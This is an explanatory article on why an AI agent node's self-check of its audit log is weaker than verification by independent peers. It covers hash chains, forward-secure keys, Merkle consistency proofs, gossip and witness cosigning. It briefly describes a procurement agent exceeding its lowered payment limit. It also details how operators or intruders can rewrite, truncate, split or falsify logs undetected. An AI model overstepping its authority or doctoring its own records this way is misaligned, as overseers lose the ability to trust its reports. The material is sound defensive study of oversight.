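# Why a node's own proof that its audit log is intact is weaker than a check by independent peers in distributed AI systems

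## What is an audit log, and what can be claimed about its integrity?

An audit log is a chronological record of which parties accessed a computer system and which operations the system performed in a given period. The definition appears in several US government security standards, which are collected in NIST's glossary entry *audit log*. People often read such logs during a dispute, mostly without having seen the events themselves, so they need a reason to believe that the log is intact. The party that keeps the log can check it and sign the result, but this is weak evidence when the same party controls the log, the software that writes it and the signing key. Since the 1990s, researchers have been working out what a second party can add.

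A distributed AI system consists of several participants, or nodes, each of which keeps its own log. A node may be an ordinary server or an AI agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent as a language model that plans a step, acts through the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats the loop. The harness is the software that runs this loop. It turns the model's output into actions (a database query, an email, a payment), feeds the results back to the model and usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the only writer in every one. Thirteen keep nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three keep an append-only log that the running software writes.

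The operator is the person or organisation that controls a node and can change its software, storage and keys. The relying party is the auditor, customer, regulator or other node that must decide whether to believe the log. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a company whose agent renews a service with a cloud provider. The provider sees an authenticated request, but not what the employee asked for or what limits the agent had. The company can send its runtime log, but it controls that log, and its account of events is what is in doubt.

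### The running example

Suppose that agents A to E belong to five different firms. A is a purchasing agent, and its firm allows it to pay at most 1,000 at a time. A's log has six entries. Entries 1 to 3 record a request for supplies, the quotes that came in and a small payment. Entry 4 records a payment of 9,000 to B's firm. Entries 5 and 6 record a delivery date and the end of the task. A's operator, or someone who has broken into A, might want to change the amount in entry 4 to 900, or delete the entry, without anyone noticing.

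Agents already make payments. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a procurement agent exceeds its limit without anyone intending harm. The agent checks its authority once, at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days. Its firm lowers the limit during the negotiation, but the agent closes the deal at the old limit.

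### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

A cryptographic hash function takes a message of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same message always gives the same hash, and nobody can in practice find two different messages that share one. A hash therefore works as a commitment. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of a sender who promises a file and gives out its hash, and who then cannot pass off different bits as that file. This guarantee holds only while finding two messages with the same hash remains impractical. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but in 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-1 hash.

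In a hash chain, each entry of a log contains the hash of the entry before it. Write $e_i$ for the content of entry $i$ and $H$ for the hash function. Then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i)$$

with some fixed starting value $h_0$. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that keeps an agent's permissions on a separate host, builds its audit log in this way. Its checker recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. If someone changes 9,000 to 900 in A's entry 4 and touches nothing else, the recomputed $h_4$ no longer matches the stored one. Repairing $h_4$ breaks $h_5$, and repairing $h_5$ breaks $h_6$, so the single value $h_6$ stands for all six entries. The calculation needs no secret, though, and anyone who can rewrite the whole chain can make a new one that passes the same check.

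A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A's signature on entry 4 shows that someone with A's key signed those bytes, but not that A made the payment. Reid and colleagues treat a signed record only as the signer's commitment to its accuracy.

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and of the single hash that summarises its contents at that length. For example, A would sign "length 6, hash $h_6$". (Many systems compute the summary from a tree of hashes instead of a chain, which makes later proofs shorter.) *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft internet standard, presents privacy as the attraction of checkpoints. A node can give outsiders its checkpoints without sharing its entries, although this reveals the log's size and how often the node issues checkpoints.

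*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches to agent records it surveys have any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. It ranks signed records highest because a third party can verify them without relying on the original system. This seems right about who signed the record but too generous about whether the record is intact, because the original system can alter an entry and sign it again if it holds the key.

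### Four meanings of "intact"

Someone who calls a log intact may be making any of four claims:

1. The log is unaltered: nobody has changed, removed or reordered an entry since the harness wrote it.
2. The log is the same for everyone: all parties who ask for it get the same history.
3. The log is complete: every event that belongs in it has an entry.
4. The log is true: what each entry describes happened, and happened that way.

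Accountants have long distinguished between the last two. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that an international auditing standard separates occurrence (the events in the books happened) from completeness (every event is in the books). In the table, A's payment of 9,000 is a fact, and what A's harness and operator do about it varies.

| What happens at A | Unaltered | Same for everyone | Complete | True |
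|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harness writes 900 in entry 4 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The harness never writes entry 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A keeps two logs, with 900 in the auditor's and 9,000 in the one for B's firm | yes, each of them | no | yes | only the one for B's firm |
| The harness writes 9,000, and the operator changes it to 900 before any outsider sees the log | no | yes | yes | no |
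| The harness writes 900 by mistake, and the operator corrects it to 9,000 before any outsider sees the log | no | yes | yes | yes |

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain detects a record that is false when written. They gave the coding harness aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Checkpoints held by outside parties would not reveal the falsehoods either. They can establish that the record existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but Mih says bluntly that such a log is still a log of false records.

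A log can be missing entries without anyone being dishonest. Dai and colleagues ran another harness, SWE-agent, unmodified. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one similar reason, 19 of 28 runs in one set left records with calls missing, yet each of those records looks complete and orderly. Zhao makes the same point with a constructed case in which a firm's signed and chained agent log passes verification and lists three emails, while the firm's mail gateway shows four. Some designers put the problem out of scope. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logger for agents, guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

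Mih lists completeness among the properties that a log with outside checkpoints establishes, but uses the word to mean only that nobody has removed an entry from the range shown. Mih concedes in the same draft that the node may never have appended some records, or may keep a separate log. Removing an entry that was once in the log is a form of alteration, so it is simpler to call it that and keep "complete" for the wider claim that no records were left out or kept elsewhere.

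The two logs in the table form a split view, meaning that different audiences see different histories of the same log, each valid by itself. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* describes how a malicious server that can tell its clients apart could give a victim entries that no other client or auditor ever sees. Checking one copy cannot detect a split view, because the fault is in the difference between the copies.

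### Who checks, and against what

Ways of checking a log can be classified by who computes the check and who holds the reference that the checker compares the log with.

In self-attestation, the node both computes the check and holds the records used for comparison. A's harness recomputes the chain, compares it with the hashes in A's own storage and signs the result with A's key. In peer verification, other nodes in the same network compute the check and compare A's log with something A cannot change. C may have kept a checkpoint from last week, and C is a witness if it also checks that each new checkpoint extends the last. D may have received a copy of the log. B's firm has its own record of the 9,000 coming in, which makes it a second writer, a party outside A's control that records the same events. In third-party verification, someone outside the network with no stake in the outcome, such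 as an audit firm that collects A's checkpoints itself, computes the check and holds the records used for comparison.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, makes similar distinctions. A first-party assessment is done by the organisation being assessed, a second-party one by someone with a user's interest in the result, and a third-party one by someone independent who has no such interest. Assessment by other members of the same group has a separate term, peer assessment. A peer deciding whether to keep trading with A has an interest in the result, so peers in an agent network will often resemble ISO's second party more than its third.

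The party that runs a check may not be the one that supplies its inputs, and when they differ, who supplies the inputs matters more. Suppose an outside auditor runs a checking program over A's log, using the hashes and checkpoint that A sent with it. Everything being compared came from A, so a match shows only that A can compute hashes that fit the log it sent, and A could have altered that log first. Li and Xia describe independent verification as control over the acceptance procedure and its inputs, and Zhao ties trust in a record to who wrote it and who could change it.

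ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It therefore classes an assessment by a consultant whom the assessed organisation controls as a first-party assessment. For a log, the checker should be free from the control of the operator as well as the node. Mih does not count a witness run by the log's producer as a witness, and calls it a replica.

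An independent verifier is one that neither the node nor its operator controls and that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the node. The second condition is needed because C's firm may have no tie to A's and still run the same harness with the same bug. If both harnesses drop an exchange between A and C, in the way SWE-agent dropped tool calls, the two logs agree but both are wrong. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail at once. Reid and colleagues see it as a particular hazard with AI agents because operators start many instances from one specification, so a single flaw appears in all of them.

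### Three adversaries

A node is faulty if it departs from the protocol for any reason, whether a crash, a break-in or dishonesty. A check's value depends on which of these it has to withstand. For logs, it helps to distinguish three adversaries by what they control and when they gained control of it.

An outsider who can reach only the storage, for instance through a stolen database password, can change 9,000 to 900 and recompute the chain, but cannot sign a new checkpoint without A's key. A's own check is good protection in this case. The outsider's best remaining option is to restore an older copy of the log along with its genuine checkpoint, which works unless A has kept a later checkpoint elsewhere.

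Much of the early research considered an intruder who takes over the whole node, keys included, at a known moment $t$. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed that the logging machine replace its secret authentication key with a one-way hash of that key after every entry and destroy the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only the current key and cannot use it to compute the key for entry 4. The intruder can still delete entries, but a trusted machine that holds the starting key will detect the loss at the next contact. The method does not protect entries written after $t$, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes. Kelsey repeated years later that such logs work only if the machine is honest at the time of writing, in a message that Travis H. (2006) passed on to a cryptography mailing list in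 *Interesting bit of a quote*.

The node or its operator may also be dishonest from the start, in which case there is no moment $t$ before which the entries deserve trust. Crosby and Wallach designed the log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) for this case. They assume an untrusted logger that is the sole author of the log and also signs it, whereas the older assumption, "forward integrity", is that the logger is honest until it fails. An untrusted logger can tamper undetected with any entry it knows nobody will audit, so detecting tampering depends on others auditing the log.

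A's operator can hide the payment without a stolen key or a later edit by having the harness write 900 instead of 9,000 on the day, then chain and sign the entry. A's log will then pass every check that uses only A's own material. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating incidents among agents, calls this adversary a "colluding recorder", someone who controls part of the logging machinery and can omit, reorder or invent entries. According to its threat model, no defence inside a single trust domain, meaning the part of the network under one authority, can defeat such a recorder. A defender can at most make the lie inconsistent with records in another domain. For A's 9,000, those would be the books of B's firm or any records that C, D and E kept.

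## What does a node prove when it checks its own log?

Suppose A sends its six entries and the signed checkpoint to an auditor. Entry 6 contains $h_5$, entry 5 contains $h_4$, and so on back to entry 1, which contains $h_0$.

### The procedure

A's own harness, the auditor or anyone else can run the check, and the steps are the same for all of them:

1. Confirm that entry 1 contains $h_0$, so that nothing comes before it.
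2. Compute $h_1 = H(h_0, 1, e_1)$ from the content of entry 1 and compare it with the value stored in entry 2. Repeat for entries 2 to 5, each time comparing the result with the value stored in the next entry.
3. Compute $h_6$ and compare it with the hash in the checkpoint, since there is no entry 7 to hold it. Compare the length too.
4. Verify the signature on the checkpoint with A's public key, the published counterpart of its secret signing key. If A also signs single entries, verify those signatures as well.

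*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agent logs, prescribes nearly the same steps and adds that timestamps must never decrease. It also requires one standard way of turning a record into bytes, because a stray space or a reordered field would otherwise change the hash. Signatures are optional, and without them the check can't detect an edit to the last record, because no later record holds its hash.

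Verifying the signature proves little if the public key came in the same package as the log, because an outsider could rewrite the log, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system that seals records of agent runs, therefore assumes that the verifier gets the key independently of the records.

### Four changes to A's log

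The symbol $e_4'$ denotes a version of entry 4 that gives the payment as 900 instead of 9,000, and $h_4'$, $h_5'$ and $h_6'$ denote the hashes that follow from it.

| What happened | Entries the verifier receives | Hash in the checkpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider edits entry 4 only | $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4', e_5, e_6$, with $h_4$ still in entry 5 | $h_6$ | fails at entry 5 |
| A edits entry 4, recomputes the later hashes and signs again | $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_4', e_5, e_6$, with $h_4'$ in entry 5 and $h_5'$ in entry 6 | $h_6'$ | passes |
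| A cuts off entries 4 to 6 | $e_1, e_2, e_3$ | $h_3$ | passes |
| A never writes the payment | $e_1, e_2, e_3, e_5, e_6$, numbered 1 to 5 | $g_5$, computed from these five entries | passes |

The outsider's edit fails the check because entry 5 still contains $h_4$. If the outsider also repaired entries 5 and 6, the check would fail at the checkpoint, which nobody without A's key can sign again.

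A's operator holds the key, so they can complete the repair with three new hashes and one new signature, leaving the old timestamps unchanged. Rewriting a longer log is also quick. The logger that Crosby and Wallach tested on a 2007 desktop computer recorded 1,750 events a second and signed a commitment for each. At that rate, an operator could rebuild and re-sign a million entries in less than ten minutes.

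Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, acknowledge this weakness in their ledger of agent actions. An operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the history, and only someone holding an earlier export would have evidence of the change. The signing keys never leave a key-management service, which stops a thief from copying them, but an operator who can request signatures from that service can still sign a rewritten history.

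A can cut off the end of the log without computing any new hashes, because a hash chain that stops early is still valid and $h_3$ is the same value it was when the log had only three entries. A may even still have a signed checkpoint from that time. Sharif's draft recommends a closing record that gives the number of records in the session, which helps against some deletions. But A can write a new closing record after entry 3. An outsider without the key can leave the closing record off, and the log then looks like it came from a crashed session, which the draft has to allow for. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that every record in a set can verify even though others are missing. Their own export once gave a reassuring default when it could not determine whether the records were complete, a mistake they have since fixed.

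If A never writes the payment, A has nothing to repair. The harness numbers the entries it writes, so the delivery date becomes entry 4 and no gap appears. Entries that are false from the start also pass, as in the experiment with the aider harness. An omission is harder to catch later than a rewrite of entry 4, because someone may have kept $h_4$ or $h_6$ from the chain that existed before the rewrite. If A omits the payment, no other chain ever existed, so every old checkpoint will match the log.

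### Why a better checking program would not help

Node A could pay 900 and log it honestly, or it could pay 9,000 and have its operator rewrite the log, timestamps included, to match the honest one. In both cases the verifier receives the same entries and hashes, with a valid signature from the same key. No procedure that checks only this material has a basis for accepting the honest log and rejecting the forged one. A stronger hash function or a cleverer program would not help, because A chose everything the verifier receives. To tell the two cases apart, the verifier needs an input that A could not choose.

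Crosby and Wallach also point out that when a logger issues a stream of signed commitments, each one corresponds to some log, but not necessarily to the same log. When A's check passes, the auditor learns that someone with A's key signed a history ending in this hash, and that the six entries are that history. The auditor does not learn when that happened or whether A had signed a different history before. Of the four claims about an intact log, the check supports only "unaltered", and only against changes by people without the key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili therefore lists an honest key holder among the assumptions of *NovaFabric*, because someone with the key can sign a false record and no later check of that record will detect it.

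### What the check is good for

Most damage to logs is probably accidental. A disk returns a wrong byte, a clean-up script removes a few lines from the middle, or a move between databases mangles some characters. None of these accidents recomputes the hashes, so the check detects them and shows where the first break is. It also detects changes by outsiders who can write to the storage but cannot sign. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, verification rejected all three classes of tampering tested.

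Maintaining a hash chain also takes little computation, because each new entry needs only one hash, however long the log already is. Signing takes most of the time. It accounted for 83 per cent of the time Crosby and Wallach's logger took to add an event, and they suggest signing only some of the commitments to save most of that. Checking a chain takes longer as the log grows, because the verifier has to recompute every hash.

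If a log passes the check but is still wrong, the error must have come from someone with the key or from the harness. If A's firm is investigating its own agent and trusts its own staff, the check rules out many possible causes, and self-attestation may be all it needs. Self-attestation may not be enough for B's firm in a dispute over the 9,000, because the check cannot rule out the people it is arguing with as the source of an error.

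### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who breaks into A may find the signing key, and the ordinary check then protects no entry, old or new. Forward-secure logging is meant to protect the old ones. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the property it aims for. Bellare and Yee (2001; first version 1998) worked out the cryptography in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) say that, under their 1998 design, an intruder can neither read entries written before the break-in nor alter or destroy them undetected.

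The design uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who wants to check the tag needs the same key. Leaving out the encryption, A computes for each entry

$$z_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(h_i), \qquad k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

and then erases $k_i$. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only $k_5$ and so cannot make the tag that $h_4'$ would need. (An intruder who gets in just before A replaces the key finds $k_4$ itself, and entry 4 is then unprotected.)

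Before the log starts, A sends $k_1$ to a trusted machine T, which can later hash it repeatedly to derive all the other keys and check every tag. If A kept $k_1$ to check its own past entries, the intruder would find it and could forge them all. The protection therefore depends on A giving up the ability to check its own log.

*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that the verifier no longer needs a secret that could also forge entries. The verifier must still get the log's first public key from a source that an intruder does not control. Otherwise the intruder could replace the log with a new one under a new key.

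Sending $k_1$ also notifies T that a log exists. In their 1998 paper, Schneier and Kelsey require the logging machine to write an abnormal closing entry if T's reply to this first message never arrives. Without that rule, an intruder could delete the entire log and blame a lost reply.

### Truncation attacks and their repairs

Ma and Tsudik found that T may miss deleted entries at its next contact with the logging machine, although Schneier and Kelsey expected it to notice any deletion. If the intruder breaks in after entry 6 and deletes entries 4 to 6, the remaining log is still valid because the tag $z_3$ covers only entries 1 to 3. T cannot tell that there were ever six entries unless it knows the current length. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack. It is an obvious attack to try, since the latest entries are the most likely to contain traces of the break-in. The schemes of Bellare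 and Yee and of Holt have the same weakness.

However, the intruder holds $k_7$ and cannot make a valid new entry 4, so the shortened log can never grow or close properly. If T expects more entries or a closing record by some date, it will catch the intruder. Otherwise, A will just look idle.

Ma and Tsudik also describe a delayed-detection attack on the 1998 design. In that design, an auditor without $k_1$ recomputes the hash chain and sends T only the last hash and the last tag. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 holds $k_5$ and can change entry 4, recompute its hash, leave the old tag $z_4$ in place, and write entries 5 and 6 with correct tags. The last tag is valid for the last hash, so T reports no problem. T finds the mismatch at $z_4$ only when it receives the full log and checks every tag.

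Their repair for truncation replaces the separate tags with a single one that covers the whole log:

$$\mu_i = H(\mu_{i-1},\, \mathrm{MAC}_{k_i}(e_i))$$

A keeps the latest $\mu$ and erases the earlier ones and the individual tags. To pass off the first three entries as the whole log, the intruder would need $\mu_3$, which A has erased. The intruder can continue from $\mu_6$ or start a new log, but T would notice a new log because it knows the original first key. A public-key version also defeats the delayed-detection attack. In that version, a certification authority certifies the first public key, and anyone can then check the log.

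With this repair, a verifier must process every entry to check one. On a laptop, the fastest of the three public-key schemes that Ma and Tsudik tried took about 5.6 milliseconds to add an entry and 21 seconds to verify 10,000. The repair also fails if a copy of the first three entries and $\mu_3$ survives where the intruder can reach it, such as in a backup. T would then still need to know the expected length.

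Linux users have had forward-secure logging for years through journald, the logging component of systemd, system software that many distributions install by default. Journald changes its key at fixed intervals, such as every 15 minutes, and the administrator keeps the verification key on another machine. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found several ways an intruder could defeat this arrangement, and built a working attack.

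Each key belongs to one interval. The worst flaw was that the verification program rejected entries newer than their key's interval but did not reject older ones. An intruder with today's key could therefore rewrite last month's entries and seal them again with that key, and verification would succeed even if the administrator had stored the verification secret correctly. Dörre and Ottenhues supplied a patch that changes only the verification program.

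The truncation flaw arose because journald changed the key but wrote no tag when an interval passed without log entries. An intruder could delete the last few intervals of a log, and the machine would appear to have been idle. Dörre and Ottenhues propose writing a tag for every interval, including empty ones, and marking the last tag of each. The verifier can then use a clock to work out how many intervals have ended, and therefore the log's expected length, without any message from the node. Entries in the unfinished interval remain exposed.

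Systemd's security contact replied in March 2023 that none of the findings was a vulnerability. This is hard to accept for the forgery flaw, because sealing exists only to stop an intruder from rewriting old entries. Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, the Linux distribution's page on the truncation flaw, lists the systemd packages in its bullseye and bookworm releases as vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), a public vulnerability database's entry on the same flaw, still carried a "disputed" flag after an update in October 2026.

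### A node that is dishonest from the start

All of these schemes assume that the node erases its old keys. Ma and Tsudik state that their logging machine behaves honestly until an attacker controls it, and Schneier and Kelsey write that they do not generally expect their "untrusted" machine to be compromised. But A's operator can copy $k_1$ before sending it to T, then use the copy to compute every later key, change any entry T has not yet received, and make tags that T will accept. T cannot check whether A has erased its old keys. Ma and Tsudik's single tag doesn't prevent this either, because an operator who plans ahead can save $\mu_3$. The operator also doesn't need the old keys if the harness writes 900 when the entry is first logged.

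Even when the operator is honest, the relying party may not know which entries the scheme protects. The guarantee covers only entries written before the break-in, so its usefulness depends on how accurately the time of the break-in can be estimated. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a careful intruder could log a fake attack hours after the real one, so that everything written in between would seem to come from an honest machine.

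They also say their method is worth using only when the node has no channel good enough to send every entry to T as it is written. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which connect to a bank's computer only occasionally. The more often someone expects a break-in, the more often the node should report, so a machine that might be compromised once a minute should send its entries at least once a minute. An AI agent that calls a remotely hosted model at every step is online whenever it is working. It could send its latest hash to another party at every step, and A's operator could not take that hash back.

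## How does a second party detect a rewritten log, or two versions of it?

At minimum, a second party can keep an old checkpoint. Suppose A has written its first four entries, including the payment of 9,000, and sends B a checkpoint. B stores it, which takes a few hundred bytes, and A then writes entries 5 and 6. If A's operator later changes 9,000 to 900, they can make A's own log consistent again, but they cannot change B's copy of the checkpoint.

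With a hash chain, B can use that copy only if A sends everything it has logged since. B starts from the stored $h_4$, adds entry 5, then entry 6, and compares the result with A's new checkpoint. For a long log this is slow, and it lets B read all of A's recent entries. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving that one randomly chosen event belongs to a chained log of 80 million events might take an 800-megabyte trace. Their design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

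### From a chain to a tree

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle introduced in a 1979 thesis, hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, the root. Write $\ell_i = H(e_i)$ for the hash of entry $i$. For A's first four entries,

$$H_{12} = H(\ell_1, \ell_2), \qquad H_{34} = H(\ell_3, \ell_4), \qquad R_4 = H(H_{12}, H_{34})$$

When A reaches six entries, the tree over the first four stays as it is, and A joins it to a small tree over the last two:

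$$H_{56} = H(\ell_5, \ell_6), \qquad R_6 = H(R_4, H_{56})$$

A's checkpoint now contains the root instead of the last hash of a chain.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose an auditor holds the checkpoint with $R_6$, and A sends it only entry 4 and three hashes, $\ell_3$, $H_{12}$ and $H_{56}$. The auditor hashes entry 4 to get $\ell_4$, combines it with $\ell_3$ to get $H_{34}$, combines that with $H_{12}$ to get $R_4$, and combines that with $H_{56}$. If the result is $R_6$, the payment the auditor received is entry 4 of the log. The auditor can check this without seeing the other five entries.

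The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds only one level. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

### Checking a longer log against an old root

A consistency proof shows that one log is the beginning of another. B holds $R_4$, and A presents a signed checkpoint with length 6 and root $R_6$. A also sends $H_{56}$, and B checks whether $H(R_4, H_{56})$ equals $R_6$. If it does, the six-entry log starts with the same four entries as before. B can then replace $R_4$ with $R_6$, so it never has to store more than one checkpoint for A.

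If the operator changes entry 4, then $\ell_4$, $H_{34}$ and $R_4$ all change, and the correctly computed root of the altered log is $R_6' = H(R_4', H_{56})$. If the operator signs $R_6'$, B will combine the old $R_4$ with whatever value A sends, and the result can equal $R_6'$ only if A finds two different inputs with the same hash. If the operator instead keeps presenting the original $R_6$, B's check passes, but anyone who reads the altered entries and recomputes the root gets $R_6'$, which doesn't match the checkpoint. A's signing key doesn't help in either case, because the hashes fail to match even when the signature is valid.

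The example is simple because the first four entries form a complete tree. If B had stored a checkpoint at length 3, its root would be $R_3 = H(H_{12}, \ell_3)$, which appears nowhere in the six-entry tree. A would then send $H_{12}$, $\ell_3$, $\ell_4$ and $H_{56}$. B would rebuild $R_3$ from the first two to confirm that they belong to the old log, then rebuild $R_6$ from all four. Both roots depend on the same first two hashes, so the first three entries are the same in both logs. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* puts the maximum length of such a proof at two to three times that of a basic inclusion proof, depending on which hashes the log may use. For a million entries, that is under 2 kilobytes.

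### What an old checkpoint leaves open

With its checkpoint at length 4, B can detect two of the changes that A's own check could not: the rewritten payment and the log cut off after entry 3. The checkpoint doesn't help if A never logged the payment.

When the proof fails, B learns that something in the first four entries changed, but not which entry or what it originally contained. The root is a hash, so B can't recover the original 9,000 from it. Someone must have a copy of the original entry to recover that value.

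The checkpoint also protects nothing until A sends it. If the operator changes entry 4 before sending B the root, the root will match the false entry from then on. A node that sends checkpoints once an hour leaves each entry open to rewriting for up to an hour. If it sends one after every entry, the operator must decide on the false amount before the checkpoint goes out, probably before knowing that anyone will dispute the payment. An operator who hears of a dispute a week later can't change the entry without B being able to detect it. This is a large practical gain, even though the log may still be false.

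### Someone has to ask for the proof

Holding $R_4$ helps B only if B asks A for a consistency proof. Crosby and Wallach therefore include auditing in their definition of a tamper-evident log. After submitting an event to the logger, a client asks for an inclusion proof and immediately passes the signed commitment it received to auditors. The auditors collect commitments from several clients and later demand proofs from the logger that these commitments are consistent with each other. Auditors can divide the commitments among themselves, provided that at least one auditor checks each commitment. Crosby and Wallach also assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

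Clients have to pass commitments on immediately because they may later want to hide what the log recorded. B's firm received the 9,000, but it might later agree with A's firm to hide the payment. B could then delete the checkpoint, but if B had sent C a copy on the day of the payment, the two firms couldn't remove the record without C's help.

*NovaFabric* seals records of agent runs, enters them in an append-only Merkle log, and defines a package of evidence that an outsider could verify with standard tools. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that no independent verifier has yet tried this. Such a log is not yet tamper-evident by Crosby and Wallach's definition, though it is ready to be.

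### Two histories, each valid

Suppose A keeps two logs from the start. A sends B the checkpoint with $R_6$, from the log where entry 4 is 9,000, and sends C the checkpoint with $R_6'$, from the log where entry 4 is 900. B and C both ask for consistency proofs at every step and receive valid ones, because each proof only checks a log against earlier versions of the same log.

After splitting the view, A must extend $R_6$ in every later checkpoint it sends to B, and $R_6'$ in every later one it sends to C. If A ever sends B a checkpoint from C's version, the proof fails. Researchers call this guarantee fork consistency. The standard example is SUNDR, a network file system for storage that its users do not trust. In SUNDR, users sign their own changes, and a server that has shown two users different histories can never again show either of them the other's new changes without detection. *Transparent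 Logs for Skeptical Clients* makes the same argument for logs, that the server has to keep up the lie forever and that one mistake about who gets which version exposes it.

This works well for a server that the same clients use for years. It is weaker for agents that deal with each other once, since A doesn't have to keep up a lie to a customer that never comes back. B and C also can't detect from fork consistency alone that they are on different histories, so they have to compare what each has seen.

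Exchanging checkpoints with other parties is called gossip. If B and C exchange checkpoints for length 6, they see at once that the roots differ, so they hold two contradictory statements that carry A's signature. Anyone with A's public key can confirm this without reading any log entries or trusting B or C. A can deny responsibility only by claiming that someone stole its key.

If B's checkpoint is for length 4 and C's is for length 6, comparing the roots doesn't reveal a contradiction, because roots for different lengths always differ. C also needs $R_4'$ and $H_{56}$, which A had to supply if C asked for a proof from length 4. These two hash to $R_6'$, so the log that C saw had root $R_4'$ at length 4. But A signed $R_4$ for that length in B's checkpoint. The two checkpoints and the two hashes are again evidence that anyone can check.

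*VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable records of conversations with language models, uses gossip between devices on the same account. Two devices exchange the signed root of the account's record over an encrypted channel. The exchange either confirms that they agree or produces evidence of a fork that a third party can later verify offline.

Gossip needs a route that the node under suspicion doesn't control. Web browsers never had a good one. Treitz and Künnemann (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, point out that browsers have no standard way to contact each other and that home routers and firewalls often make them unreachable. An earlier scheme that relayed the gossip through web servers is now deprecated. *Fortress* (2026) proposes using people's existing connections, such as their contact lists in a messaging app. Agents can gossip more easily than browsers,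 because B and C can attach A's latest checkpoint to messages they already send each other. But if A knows which of its partners never talk to one another, it can show them different versions of its log. Gossip also guarantees detection only eventually, which may be after the goods have left the warehouse.

### Witnesses that sign first

Witness cosigning moves the comparison to before anyone relies on the checkpoint. Syta and colleagues proposed in 2016 that an authority's statements should carry the signatures of many witnesses, so that clients could refuse any statement without them. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, describes the version that current logs use, in a tutorial on building a directory of encryption keys. Applied to A, it works as follows:

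1. A sends each witness its new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that witness saw.
2. The witness verifies A's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness adds its own signature and the time, and stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
4. A attaches these cosignatures to the checkpoint. A relying party rejects any checkpoint that lacks the cosignatures its policy requires.

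Suppose D has cosigned $R_6$ at length 6. If A then asks D to cosign $R_6'$ at the same length, D refuses, because no valid proof connects the two. C's firm requires D's cosignature, so it never accepts the version with 900. This protection works as long as everyone who relies on the log requires a cosignature from at least one honest witness in common.

A witness stores one checkpoint per log and verifies a short proof each time, however long the log is. Valsorda found that waiting for witnesses added less than a second to each new checkpoint. The cosignature's timestamp also helps detect truncation, because it shows how old a checkpoint is. Valsorda's original code did not check the timestamp, so the server could have hidden new entries from the people monitoring it. Adding the check took about 15 lines of code.

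Witnesses do not read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices. A witness can confirm that this log only grows, but not that the firmware in it is legitimate. D's signature therefore shows only that C and B's firm are arguing about the same log.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects web browsing. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name. Hundreds of certificate authorities can sign one for any domain, so a single careless or dishonest authority can let an attacker impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to enter the certificates they issue in public Merkle logs. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise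 to include it within a set time, typically 24 hours, and the authority usually puts that promise in the certificate.

| Who checks | What they check | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The certificate carries promises from at least two logs | The public keys of the logs it trusts |
| Monitor | The log's entries produce the published root, and each checkpoint extends the last | Earlier checkpoints |
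| Domain owner, often through a monitor | Every certificate in the owner's name is one the owner asked for | The owner's own records |
| Google's auditing service | Logs contain the certificates they promised to include | Promises sent in by Chrome users who opted in |

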